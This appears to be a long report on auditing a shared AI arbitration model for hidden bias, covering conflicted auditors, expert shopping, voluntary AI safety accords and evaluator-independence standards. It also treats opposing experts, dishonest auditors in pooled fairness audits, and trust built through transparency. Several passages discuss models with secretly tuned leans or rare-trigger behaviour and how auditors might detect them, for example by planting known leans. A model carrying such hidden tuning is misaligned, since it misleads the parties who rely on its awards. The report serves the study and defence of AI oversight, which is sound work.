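Loyalty can also affect how an expert presents an accurate score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a 2014 survey of 109 evaluators. Those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to compare an offender with a high-risk group, which makes the offender look more dangerous at the same score. An AI auditor can also influence how a result looks by choosing which measure to report, such as the 0.05 or the 0.20 for the same 400 building disputes.

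### How a stake reaches the findings

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) distinguishes hired guns from experts who unconsciously try to be good team members and from outliers whose existing views led a lawyer to pick them. Only the hired guns are dishonest, so a penalty for lying would not affect the other two groups.

Fees influence an auditor most directly when the client can refuse to pay for an unwelcome report or hire a different auditor next time. A fixed fee paid in advance removes the first threat but not the second. An auditor may also soften a report to keep access to the developer's next model, even when somebody else is paying.

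Auditors can become loyal to the company they audit without any threat. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither offers a measurement of this effect, but the forensic experts changed their scores after much less contact.

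A client can also get the result it wants from honest auditors by limiting what they examine. If the arbitration service asks only for a swap test, the auditor can truthfully report no effect without examining the strict reading of notice clauses. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools, but whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

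Finally, a party can choose among auditors after seeing what they find. Lawyers call this expert shopping. If one expert gives an unfavourable opinion, the party asks another and shows the tribunal only the opinion it likes.

Expert shopping can produce false evidence even if every expert is honest and competent. Suppose the model has no lean at all, and Kessler hires ten experts who each run a swap test on their own 400 pairs. With a standard error of 0.025, each has a 2.5% chance of finding a statistically significant lean towards Dunmore by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

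1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

With 20 experts, the chance of at least one false finding rises to about 40%. Kessler could then present a correctly calculated report by an unbiased expert, and the report would not show that the other 19 found nothing. Dunmore could do the reverse with a model that does have a lean of 0.05, because a test of that size misses such a lean about half the time. With two attempts, Dunmore would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one clean report.

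### What the White House accord requires

AI companies have so far mostly chosen their own outside assessors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies with the most advanced models:

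1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they raise.

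The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it says that laws might follow. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

Under the accord's clause on outside assessment, a company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do this, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An assessor could even judge controls it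 helped design.

Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and the article discloses this. The firm could gain from stricter rules on who may assess AI companies, but the objection to the wording is valid regardless of who makes it. Desai's interest matters more when judging the proposed remedies, which include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Gujarat already had both, requiring audit teams to have relevant degrees and regular recertification, but the teams still reported compliance far too often while the factories were hiring them.

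A "partner" whom the company chooses and pays is in much the same position as those auditors. The accord also sends the findings to a committee of the company's board, which may have little reason to share them with customers. And it covers safety controls, so a company could comply fully even if its arbitration model favoured owners in every case. Kessler and Dunmore would need to commission a separate audit to check for that bias.

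### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems, has tried to define independence more precisely. Its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers specific types of conflict.

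Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist has large gaps:

| Situation | How AEF-1 treats it, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|
| A member of the evaluation staff also works for the developer or a direct competitor | The checklist asks about it |
| A member of staff recently left the developer, or has a job offer from it | No specific question |
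| A competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose the stake, but the rule against control covers only the developer |
| A sister of the evaluator holds shares in the developer | No specific question |
| The evaluator fears losing access to the developer's next model | The standard does not deal with it |
| A donor to the evaluator owns shares in AI companies | The evaluator need not disclose it |

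Other fields have stricter rules. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. Two US heart associations treat a tie to a competitor as relevant when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

Two of Bak-Coleman's examples are from November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic while one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. The checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was accurate. OpenAI also announced that Goodfire would assess it from inside. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. The announcements do not establish whether Anthropic still holds its stake or has any control over Goodfire.

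These examples show possible conflicts, not biased findings. METR disclosed the job discussions in its own assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's source, although the checklist had not asked about them. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers job offers and relatives already, but it relies on evaluators to recognise which of their interests are relevant, and the forensic experts were poor judges of their own bias. Evaluators could answer a specific question about job offers with almost no effort and without having to judge whether the offers might bias them.

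The Forum's supporters had pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after an earlier post criticised its members' ties to the AI industry. The second post, published on 3 December 2026, partly responds to that defence. Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors is the most relevant to a shared model. An evaluator that Dunmore controls is at least as dangerous to Kessler as one that the developer controls, and a ban on only developer-controlled evaluators would not exclude it.

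### Remedies and the evidence for them

Random assignment prevents a party from choosing a lenient auditor, and it removes an auditor's reason to build a reputation for leniency. Kessler and Dunmore could agree on a list of qualified firms and pick one by the same kind of coin toss that produces a training seed. This only helps if the list is long enough and the firms on it don't all depend on the same developer. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can examine a large language model thoroughly. The developer should also have to give the chosen firm access, because otherwise it can still punish critics by shutting them out.

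The researchers had already assigned the forensic experts to a side at random, so random assignment would not have helped them, but hiding the side from the expert might. In a swap test, somebody else can replace the companies' names in the results with "Party A" and "Party B", so that the expert chooses the statistics and writes up the findings before learning which party the lean favours. Hiding the side is harder when the expert has to read the awards, because they would reveal who the builder was.

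Pooled payment weakens the client's hold over the auditor and can also make an audit affordable. If an audit costs $300,000 and the arbitration service handles 3,000 disputes a year, charging each party $50 would cover it. The service should not control the fund, because then it would become the client. In Gujarat, the money came from outside the factories and the researchers assigned the auditors.

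Repeat checks probably accounted for much of the improvement in Gujarat's audits, although the experiment cannot prove it. Duflo and colleagues argue that without checks, side payments could easily undermine a higher fee. A swap test is easy to repeat. But if the auditor reports only that a search for hidden tuning found nothing, repeating the search may show only that two firms failed to find any.

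Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that suits this problem better, in which the client secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. An audit fund could include models with a known, planted lean among the ones it assigns, much like those in AuditBench. If one assignment in five is such a model, an auditor who always reports "nothing found" without looking has an 89% chance of receiving at least one of them over ten assignments. The fund would also have to assign some models it believes are clean, or auditors could score well by accusing every model.

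A single miss would not prove bad faith, because honest auditors miss hidden behaviour too. The fund would need to compare auditors over many assignments, as was done for the accuracy payments in Gujarat. It would also have to make the planted models indistinguishable from ordinary assignments, because auditors who recognised them might work hard only on those.

The evidence for disclosure is weaker. Everyone in Gujarat knew that the factories were paying their auditors, and the false reports continued. Readers who know about a conflict can be careful, but they don't know how far to correct a finding, and a conflicted auditor's report may still be right. Disclosure is more useful against expert shopping. If each company had to register every audit before it began and hand over every result, Dunmore would see all 20 of Kessler's reports and could point out that 19 found nothing. A company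 could still consult experts secretly, so the tribunal might accept only audits registered in advance.

A right to publish prevents a client from suppressing an unfavourable report. Amodei's proposal for Anthropic includes such a right, but the company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, though not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Krywko quotes Edwards's reply that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Neither experiment tested a right to publish, and it would not stop an auditor from softening the report before publishing it. In a private dispute, the two companies could get much of the benefit by requiring the auditor to send them both the full report at the same time, and by naming someone in advance to rule on any request to withhold part of it.

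## Can auditors from opposing sides reach a reliable finding together?

Instead of looking for a neutral auditor, Kessler and Dunmore could also each send their own expert and rely on each expert to report whatever the other left out. This can produce a reliable finding if the experts can check each other's evidence and have similar skill and access. Those conditions often fail, but the companies can prevent some failures by agreeing on a protocol before the audit.

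### What silence from both experts would mean

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyses cases where interested parties supply evidence that others can verify. A party can withhold such evidence but cannot forge it. If the model leans towards builders, Dunmore's expert will report it, because the lean gives Dunmore grounds to challenge awards, and if it leans towards owners, Kessler's expert will report it. If neither expert reports anything, the model probably has no lean that they could find.

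In theory, one interested expert can be enough for a reliable finding. Suppose a referee rules on challenges to the model and knows that Dunmore's expert has completed a swap test. The expert would have published a result that helped Dunmore, so if the expert stays silent, the referee can infer that the result hurt Dunmore. This works only if the referee knows what the expert measured and which result Dunmore wanted, and is sceptical enough to draw the inference.

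Many people are not that sceptical. In the experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Milgrom and Roberts found that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the need for a knowledgeable, sceptical referee. If Dunmore's expert hides the model's lean towards owners, the referee doesn't have to guess, because Kessler's expert will report it.

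### Experts with unequal skill or access

Silence is informative only if the expert would probably have found the lean. Suppose the referee starts with a 20% suspicion that the model favours owners. Kessler's expert would detect such a lean half the time, as in the earlier test with 400 pairs, and never reports one that doesn't exist. If the expert reports nothing, the probability of a lean towards owners falls to

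(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

Suppose there is about a 20% chance that the model has a hidden lean before an expert examines it. If the expert would detect a lean 95% of the time and reports none, the chance falls to about 1%. If the lean has a rare trigger and the expert would find it only 5% of the time, the chance is still 19%, so the lack of a report is almost no evidence that the model has no lean.

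The results are also lopsided if Dunmore's expert is much better than Kessler's. The referee will then hear about nearly every lean towards builders and few of those towards owners. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information Gatekeepers*, modelled two adversaries who pay for evidence to influence a decision. When evidence becomes more expensive for one, that one collects less and the other collects more. People in their laboratory test behaved much as predicted. A developer that makes access harder for Kessler's expert could therefore also encourage Dunmore's expert to search more.

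Unequal stakes have a similar effect. An association of owners may care about hundreds of future awards, while Kessler cares about one. *Searching for evidence* (Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach, 2019) models a firm and a regulator who can each look for evidence on three issues. The firm gains more from winning, so it always searches all the issues. The regulator may give up when all three are open but start searching if the rules exclude one. The judge then learns nothing about the excluded issue but hears from both sides about the others, which can lead to better decisions overall.

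Kessler might therefore do better with an audit limited to late notice and defective work than with one covering every clause in the contract. But the model may favor one side on a clause that the companies excluded.

### Evidence that is hard to check or expensive to present

Each expert can check the other's swap tests by rerunning them, but this doesn't work for opinions about the model's internal activity or for results on cases that the other refuses to share. Vaccari (2023) found that two well-informed opponents who can misreport at a cost may leave the decision maker misinformed.

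Presenting genuine evidence can also burden an auditor, for example by revealing trade secrets or taking weeks of lawyers' time. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) showed in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that when disclosure is burdensome, adding an opponent can make an expert disclose less.

Suppose Kessler's expert has weak evidence that would justify a 50% belief in a lean towards owners. If the expert stays silent, the referee's belief will be 40%. Presenting the evidence is a burden equivalent to losing 8 points, but it raises the referee's belief by 10, so a lone expert would present it. If Dunmore's expert might also present evidence, Kessler's expert can expect the referee's belief to rise without speaking. Kessler's expert considers 50% correct, and so expects any further evidence to move the referee towards 50% on average, say from 40% to 44%. Presenting would then add only 6 points,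 so Kessler's expert stays silent.

The referee can be worse informed with two experts who want opposite results than with only one expert. Kartik and colleagues see this as qualifying the usual argument for adversarial procedures in arbitration and litigation. They found that the referee is better informed with two experts when experts lose something by hiding evidence, because each expert's disclosures then encourage the other to disclose more. An audit should therefore make results easy to submit and penalise anyone who hides them.

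### A lean that suits both companies

The argument for opposing experts also fails when the lean benefits both sides. Suppose the model tends to blame delays on subcontractors. Dunmore gets its deduction, and Kessler recovers the money from an electrician who took no part in the arbitration. Both experts might discover the lean and have no reason to report it.

Similarly, two states on a river might both be content with a model that underestimates how much water a third state needs. The simplest remedy is to let the third party appoint an expert too, or at least see all the test results. This works only if the companies or states can identify everyone the model might harm.

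### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral expert

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to prefer partisans even when a neutral expert is available. According to *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), the argument starts from the fact that it is hard to verify what information an expert has gathered. The final decision is easier to verify, so the expert's pay depends on that.

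Suppose there may be evidence that the model leans towards owners in some disputes and towards builders in others. Searching for either kind of evidence costs an expert $12,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the referee changes nothing, just as if both had failed.

A neutral expert who is paid only if the referee makes a change has a 40% chance of payment after one search and a 48% chance after both (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search adds just 8 points because it may cancel the first, so it is worth $12,000 to the expert only if the fee is at least $150,000. At that fee, the expected payment after both searches is $72,000. If each search succeeds at least half the time, no fee makes the second search worthwhile, because it doesn't raise the chance of payment.

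Two partisans are cheaper. Each is paid only if the referee makes a change in their client's favour, so searching raises each partisan's chance of payment by 24 percentage points (0.4 × 0.6). A fee of $50,000 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the expected total payment to both is $24,000, equal to the cost of the two searches.

The argument is weaker if somebody can reward a neutral expert directly for thoroughness, for example by planting known leans in some of the models and rewarding the expert for finding them. Fees that depend on winning also give an expert a reason to invent evidence, which the theory assumes is impossible.

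Beniers and colleagues also point out that when the searches take time, Kessler's expert may find something first. Dunmore's expert can then achieve a draw at best, and may stop looking unless a draw also pays. Keeping both experts working costs less if they search one after the other, but the audit takes longer.

### Accusing a model that may be fair

A party can also gain by alleging a lean that it doesn't believe in. Suppose Kessler thinks the model is fair but expects a human arbitrator to be more forgiving about the telephone call and award $110,000 instead of $60,000. A challenge costs $5,000 and has a 20% chance of replacing the model's award with the human's. On average, Kessler gains

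0.2 × $50,000 − $5,000 = $5,000

Dunmore may gain from a baseless challenge even if it fails, because it keeps Kessler's money while the audit continues.

A charge for failed challenges would discourage this. If Kessler had to pay $15,000 after losing, the same challenge would cost it $7,000 on average. With a 60% chance of success, Kessler would still gain $19,000 on average, and it would break even at about 31%. But the charge would deter a small builder with a genuine complaint about a lean that is hard to prove. The companies could waive it for any failed challenge that met an agreed standard of evidence.

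They could also require each side to raise its objections to the model before seeing the award. Afterward, they would consider only evidence that a side could not reasonably have found earlier.

### False alarms from honest tests

Honest experts can accuse a fair model too, if they run enough tests. Suppose they test five kinds of claim, at four levels of value, in two languages. That makes 40 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

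1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% for 20 tests

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87% for all 40

On average, the 40 tests produce two false alarms, one in each direction. Each expert could then report a statistically significant result that helps their own client.

The standard correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.00125. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the tests overlap, but real leans become harder to detect. A swap test that needed 784 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a lean of 0.05 now needs about 1,650. With 784 pairs, it would detect the lean only about a third of the time.

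Alternatively, the experts could run all 40 tests at the 5% level and repeat any significant test on new cases. They would report a lean only if the second result was also significant and in the same direction. A false alarm has a 2.5% chance of passing the second test, so with two expected false alarms, the overall risk of reporting a false lean is again at most 5%. This takes far fewer cases than running every test with 1,650 pairs, but requiring two significant results makes it easier to miss a real lean.

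The experts need to choose between these methods before they see any results.

### A joint protocol

Kessler and Dunmore could combine these precautions as follows:

1. Before either company sees an award, they agree on the tests, the thresholds, the size of lean that matters and the consequence of each possible result.
2. Each side writes 400 pairs of test cases. Each may strike out up to 40 of the other's pairs as unrealistic.
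3. Each side keeps 100 of its pairs secret and publishes a commitment to them. The arbitration service commits to its model before anyone reveals those cases.
4. Both experts get the same model version, tools, number of runs and deadline. A shared log records every run, and the developer sends any information to both experts.
5. The experts exchange their results and write a joint statement. For each disagreement, they name a test that would settle it.
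6. A referee whom both sides accept reruns disputed results. The referee uses the same cases and random seeds if the dispute is about a calculation, and new cases if it is about chance.
7. If the experts still disagree by a fixed date, a deadlock rule applies.

Letting both sides write cases helps because each knows which disputes worry it. The report should give the results for each side's cases separately. Suppose the model favours Dunmore by 0.09 on Kessler's 400 pairs and by 0.01 on Dunmore's own. The average is 0.05, but the difference of 0.08 is more than twice its standard error of about 0.035. The model therefore probably favours Dunmore mainly in the kinds of dispute that Kessler chose, and the experts can then ask how common those disputes are.

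The service sees each secret case when an expert runs it, so the experts can use it as a secret test only once.

Any rule for what happens when the auditors deadlock will favor one side. Dunmore gains from preventing agreement if the award then stands, and Kessler gains if it lapses. If the dispute goes to a human arbitrator instead, Kessler might get a better result than it did from the model. The companies could reduce the incentive to block agreement by agreeing that any party that withholds cases or refuses a rerun loses. The deadlock rule would then apply only to honest disagreements, and the companies would have to negotiate it in advance.

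### Joint statements and experts heard together

English courts already use something like the fifth step. A judge can order opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on and why. The experts' agreement doesn't bind the parties unless the parties accept it, so Kessler and Dunmore should say in advance which findings they will accept.

The experts can also give evidence at the same time, which lawyers call concurrent expert evidence or "hot-tubbing". Edmond, Ferguson and Ward note in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence* that the practice takes several forms and the experts may question each other directly. England borrowed it from Australia. The background, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Manchester Concurrent Evidence Pilot*, was concern about the length and cost of expert reports and about experts' objectivity.

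English judges have had the power to order concurrent expert evidence, in which opposing experts testify together, since 2013. The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016) drew on the views of judges, lawyers and experts who had experience of it. According to the law firm Stewarts' summary, the report concluded that the practice improves expert evidence, focuses attention on the disputed issues, saves court time and helps judges decide those issues. The firm also notes that lawyers had shown little interest in choosing it voluntarily.

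Opinions on cost were more divided. Hill Dickinson, another law firm, reports that 45% of the experts surveyed believed hot-tubbing had saved the parties money and 35% believed it had not. Judges said it saved time at trial but added hours of preparation. The rules committee for the civil courts later adopted several of the Council's recommendations (HSF Kramer, 2017). Locke (2016), in *Time to empty the tub?*, questioned the method's effectiveness after recent experience at trial.

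This evidence is mostly participants' opinions. It suggests that judges find the method useful, but not that they reach more correct decisions with it. A judge who hears two experts together might still believe the more confident one. An AI audit has an advantage here because the experts can often rerun a disputed test during the hearing and show everyone the result.

### Adversarial collaboration

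Scientists who disagree sometimes design a study together, which they call an adversarial collaboration. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, trace the first explicit example to the 1980s, when two teams had got markedly different results in separate experiments on setting goals at work. Participants try to define in advance which results would reduce their confidence in their own theories. Many collaborations also use a neutral mediator.

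In a well-known case, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. In 2023 they published a joint analysis with Barbara Mellers and concluded that happiness did level off, but only among the least happy people. Opposing experts auditing an arbitration model could similarly find that it favours one side, but only in disputes about late notice.

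McQueen and Müller also propose a procedure for disagreements that experiments can't easily settle. The critic must first state the strongest version of the opposing view, supervised by someone who holds it, and then raise objections. Kessler's expert could begin by writing the best innocent explanation for the model's strictness, perhaps that courts enforce notice clauses this way. Dunmore's expert would correct it, and the two would look for a test case in which the innocent explanation and hidden tuning predict different awards.

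Published collaborations probably make this seem to work more often than it does, because one that collapses may never produce a paper. In McQueen and Müller's procedure, the participants publish only if they have met an agreed condition for progress. Scientists can also gain from admitting they were partly wrong, because they can publish the revised theory. Kessler would gain nothing from such an admission and might lose $50,000, so the two companies need a referee and a deadlock rule that scientists can often do without.

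### Auditors who pool their results

Associations of builders and owners could also pool tests from many members. In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues simulated auditors who each checked the same decisions for a different kind of unequal treatment, such as by gender or marital status. When two auditors shared their queries and the answers, their average error fell by between 17.4% and 24.6%. Doubling each auditor's own queries should reduce it by about 29%, so the borrowed queries were almost as useful as extra queries of their own.

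Planning queries together sometimes made the results worse as more auditors joined. The plan gave every combination of characteristics the same number of queries. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, so a combination that covered 30% of the population would get only about 3% of the queries. With five auditors, sharing only the results worked better than planning the queries together. Builders and owners should also avoid using most of their tests on rare combinations of clauses.

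Those auditors were all honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some auditors are dishonest. Each auditor keeps its cases confidential and reports only the number of queries about each of two groups and the number of favourable answers for each. In one test with 20 honest auditors, the true gap between the groups was 0.23, and a model passed as fair if its measured gap was at most 0.05. Two dishonest auditors reporting invented counts were enough to make the model pass.

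Their defence, called Auditopus, divides the audit into rounds and compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor draws cases from the same collection every time, so the results vary only by chance. The dishonest auditors in the study kept changing their numbers to cancel out everyone else's. If new counts differ by S standard deviations from what the auditor's history predicts, they get a weight of

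1 ÷ (1 + S)²

A difference of one standard deviation reduces the weight to a quarter. S can be at most 8, which reduces it to 1/81.

Biswas and colleagues tested the defence on a language model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. The audits had 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones.

| How the auditors combined their results | Audits that passed an unfair model | Average error in the measured gap |
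|---|---|---|
| Adding up all the counts | 97% | 0.158 |
| Taking the median rate for each group | 24% | 0.135 |
| Averaging the rates after dropping the extremes | 41% | 0.090 |
| Auditopus | 3% | 0.034 |

The median and the trimmed average did badly partly because honest auditors with unusual cases look like outliers. Auditopus failed only when the gap was 0.063, barely above the limit.

Pooled counts can still mislead when the auditors hold different kinds of cases. Suppose a builders' association finds that the model accepts 72 of 90 claims by builders (80%) and 9 of 10 by owners (90%). An owners' association finds that it accepts 2 of 10 claims by builders (20%) and 27 of 90 by owners (30%). In both sets, the acceptance rate is 10 percentage points higher for owners, but the pooled rates are 74% for builders and 36% for owners.

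Biswas and colleagues use the combined figure because they assume that the pooled cases represent everyone the model serves. In this example, the combined figure mostly reflects which claims each association happened to collect. Swap tests avoid this problem because they give every auditor equal numbers of claims by each side.

Auditopus may not catch an auditor who tells the same lie in every round. Biswas and colleagues argue that such an auditor can no longer adjust the lie to cancel out the honest results, but an expert who wanted to exaggerate a lean would not need to adjust anything. The experiments covered only attempts to make unfair models look fair, and honest auditors were always in the majority, which two opposing experts cannot guarantee. Kessler and Dunmore would therefore need the shared log and the referee's reruns. Pooled counts are better suited to large associations whose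 members can't show each other their contracts.

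## Do transparency and verification lead opposing parties to trust a shared model?

A joint finding that the model is fair helps Kessler and Dunmore only if both companies believe it. Transparency and verification can bring opposing parties to accept a shared model, as they did in a negotiation over deep-sea mining in the 1970s. But disclosure raised trust in some experiments and lowered it in others, often regardless of whether the system deserved trust. None of these experiments gave two parties in a real dispute the same model.

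### Trust and justified trust

A party trusts a model if it is willing to rely on the model's outputs. That trust is justified only if the party has good evidence that the model is fair and accurate enough for the purpose. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) calls trust "calibrated" when it matches what AI can reliably do.

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), for example, participants rated eight statements on a five-point scale. Other studies observe behaviour, such as whether people follow a system's suggestions or check its sources. To measure whether trust is justified, researchers also need to know when the system is right. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) therefore used true and false texts and compared 81 people's confidence in them with whether the texts were true.

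People's trust in models can fall while their judgement of which models deserve trust improves. Suppose a builders' association considers 100 arbitration models, of which 50 are fair and 50 secretly favour owners. Its members accept 45 of the fair models and 40 of the biased ones, so they accept 85 models but judge only 55 correctly. After reading audits, they accept 40 of the fair models and 5 of the biased ones, so they accept only 45 models but judge 85 correctly. A questionnaire that measured only trust would make the audits look like a failure because it would show the drop in acceptance but not the gain in accuracy.

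### MIT's model of deep-sea mining

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which began its main work in 1974, involved more than 150 countries. One of the hardest questions was how much mining companies should pay an international authority for collecting nodules, metal-rich lumps on the deep ocean floor. Developing countries expected large profits and wanted large payments. Industrialised countries worried that many mines would barely be profitable. Nobody had built such a mine, so neither side had real accounts to cite.

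A computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped break the deadlock. Lance Antrim, who helped build it, tells the story in *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution* (Nyhart, 1985). The model began as part of a graduate thesis on how regulation affects mining companies' investment decisions, and the first calculations took more than a day by hand. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration then paid MIT to expand the model and computerize it.

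The MIT team estimated the cost of each part of an imaginary mining operation from company proposals, patents and similar equipment in other industries. The model combined these costs with assumed metal prices, taxes and payments to the authority. It then calculated the project's internal rate of return, which is the rate r that solves

Σ CFₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ = 0

where CFₜ is the money the project gains or loses in year t. For example, a project that costs $100 million now and returns $121 million in two years has a rate of return of 10%. Delegates could use the model to see how much a proposed payment would reduce a mine's return.

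Developing countries had good reasons to suspect the model. The US government had paid for it and wanted to use it to regulate American mining companies. The US delegation had already used it to analyse royalties, and a member of the MIT team had gone to work for the US Department of Commerce.

In late 1978 Ambassador Koh of Singapore, who chaired the negotiating group, was looking for a way to move the talks forward. On the recommendation of the head of the US delegation, MIT offered the model to the whole conference. The team presented it at an all-day Saturday workshop hosted by a group of church organisations away from the UN grounds, so the conference did not appear to have already accepted the model.

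Representatives of the European mining industry criticised the model at the workshop. Antrim believes they did so partly because they disliked having an independent source of information about their operations. The criticism and MIT's replies helped convince leaders from developing countries that the model was not biased against them. Ambassador Evensen of Norway, whom those countries respected, then asked MIT to evaluate his proposal. He said he would use the results to revise it, and this secured the model's acceptance.

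Every delegation could read the report on the model's assumptions and question the MIT team. A smaller version ran on an Apple II computer in New York, so delegates could test proposals quickly. Former MIT staff who had joined the US delegation maintained that computer, so one party's employees were operating the shared model. When Koh's advisers used it to test dozens of possible compromises, the US delegation agreed that only Koh's group would see the results.

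### What the model changed

The model showed negotiators how their proposals would affect mines with different levels of profit. The United States used it to examine a draft under 14 scenarios and found that the draft put a relatively heavy burden on the least profitable mines. Koh's final compromise in 1979 included royalties of 2%, rising later to 4%, and a share of mining profits that rose in steps from 35% to as much as 70%. MIT tested the compromise under six scenarios, including these three:

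| Scenario | Return without payments | Return with payments | Total paid to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low profit | 9.8% | 8.6% | $429 million |
| Medium profit | 15.4% | 13.8% | $574 million |
| High profit | 26.6% | 23.9% | $1,964 million |

This arrangement suited both sides because they expected different things. Countries that expected rich mines anticipated large payments, while countries that expected poor mines anticipated low charges. The two sides had to agree on how the model calculated its results, but not on which scenario would come true.

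The payment terms stayed in place through the remaining three years of negotiations. When the United States later reviewed the treaty, it requested many changes but none to these terms. This is strong evidence that the parties accepted the result, but nobody found out whether the model's forecasts were right. A 1994 agreement set the payment terms aside before commercial mining had begun.

Antrim credits the model's technical detail, its adaptability, the outside reviews, equal access and the team's integrity. But this is a single case described by one of the model's builders, so it is not possible to tell which of these mattered most. Koh had also spent a year educating the negotiating group about mining before the model arrived. Some delegates objected to relying on models at all. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, complained in 1978 that experts were reducing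 delegates to "mere spectators".

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1981) examined four negotiations that used models, including this one. Sebenius argues that an apparently independent model lets a party change its position in response to the results without appearing to give in to its opponent. But the results may be irrelevant when the parties' basic values clash. For example, if Kessler and Dunmore disagree about whether a telephone call should ever count as notice, a better calculation won't settle it.

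Kessler and Dunmore could copy the outside reviews and the equal access, but they could not examine a language model's assumptions the way the delegates examined the cost of a ship or the price of nickel. MIT's model also left the decision to the delegates, whereas an arbitration model proposes one.

### Hopes and fears about shared rivers

States that share a river also disagree about numbers, and some hope that AI could provide figures that both sides accept. Kim and Ahmad (2025) interviewed 16 experts on water diplomacy for *Making water knowledge with Artificial Intelligence* in October and November 2023. Eleven were practitioners, including former diplomats, and five were scholars.

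Many of the experts hoped that satellite images and machine learning would produce better forecasts and data that no single government controlled. Vietnam already uses machine learning to predict water levels in upstream reservoirs on the Red River, because China shares too little data. Public data can also encourage more openness. One practitioner said that a country began releasing its hourly river readings twice a day instead of once after being asked to.

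The experts also feared that stronger states would manipulate the data, or that weaker states would believe they had. One described a country that refuses to use a shared system because its larger neighbour could manipulate it. Another recalled that weaker countries distrusted a dataset because a stronger country stored it. This expert doubted that AI could help when the underlying problem is that the parties distrust each other.

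Independent data could weaken cooperation. Kim (2025) warns in *Shall We Ask ChatGPT About Water During Negotiation?* that a downstream state with its own satellite data may see less need to negotiate with the state upstream. An AI tool could also reduce existing trust if either state suspects the other of skewing it for diplomatic advantage.

Publishing a model's code helps only those who can examine it. One scholar estimated that perhaps 10 to 15 countries could build a sophisticated river model. A state without that expertise would need help from specialists it trusted, much as delegates at the Law of the Sea conference could question the MIT team.

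These interviews record what experts expected, and AI has changed greatly since 2023. Only four of the 16 experts were based outside the Global North, and only four were women. Kim and Ahmad knew of no countries that jointly used AI-enabled remote sensing to manage shared water, so the experts could not say how opposing states had reacted to such a system. Swedish Defence University (2025), where Kim works, says the benefits of AI in water diplomacy are still largely hypothetical.

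### What parties can check in the AI Arbitrator

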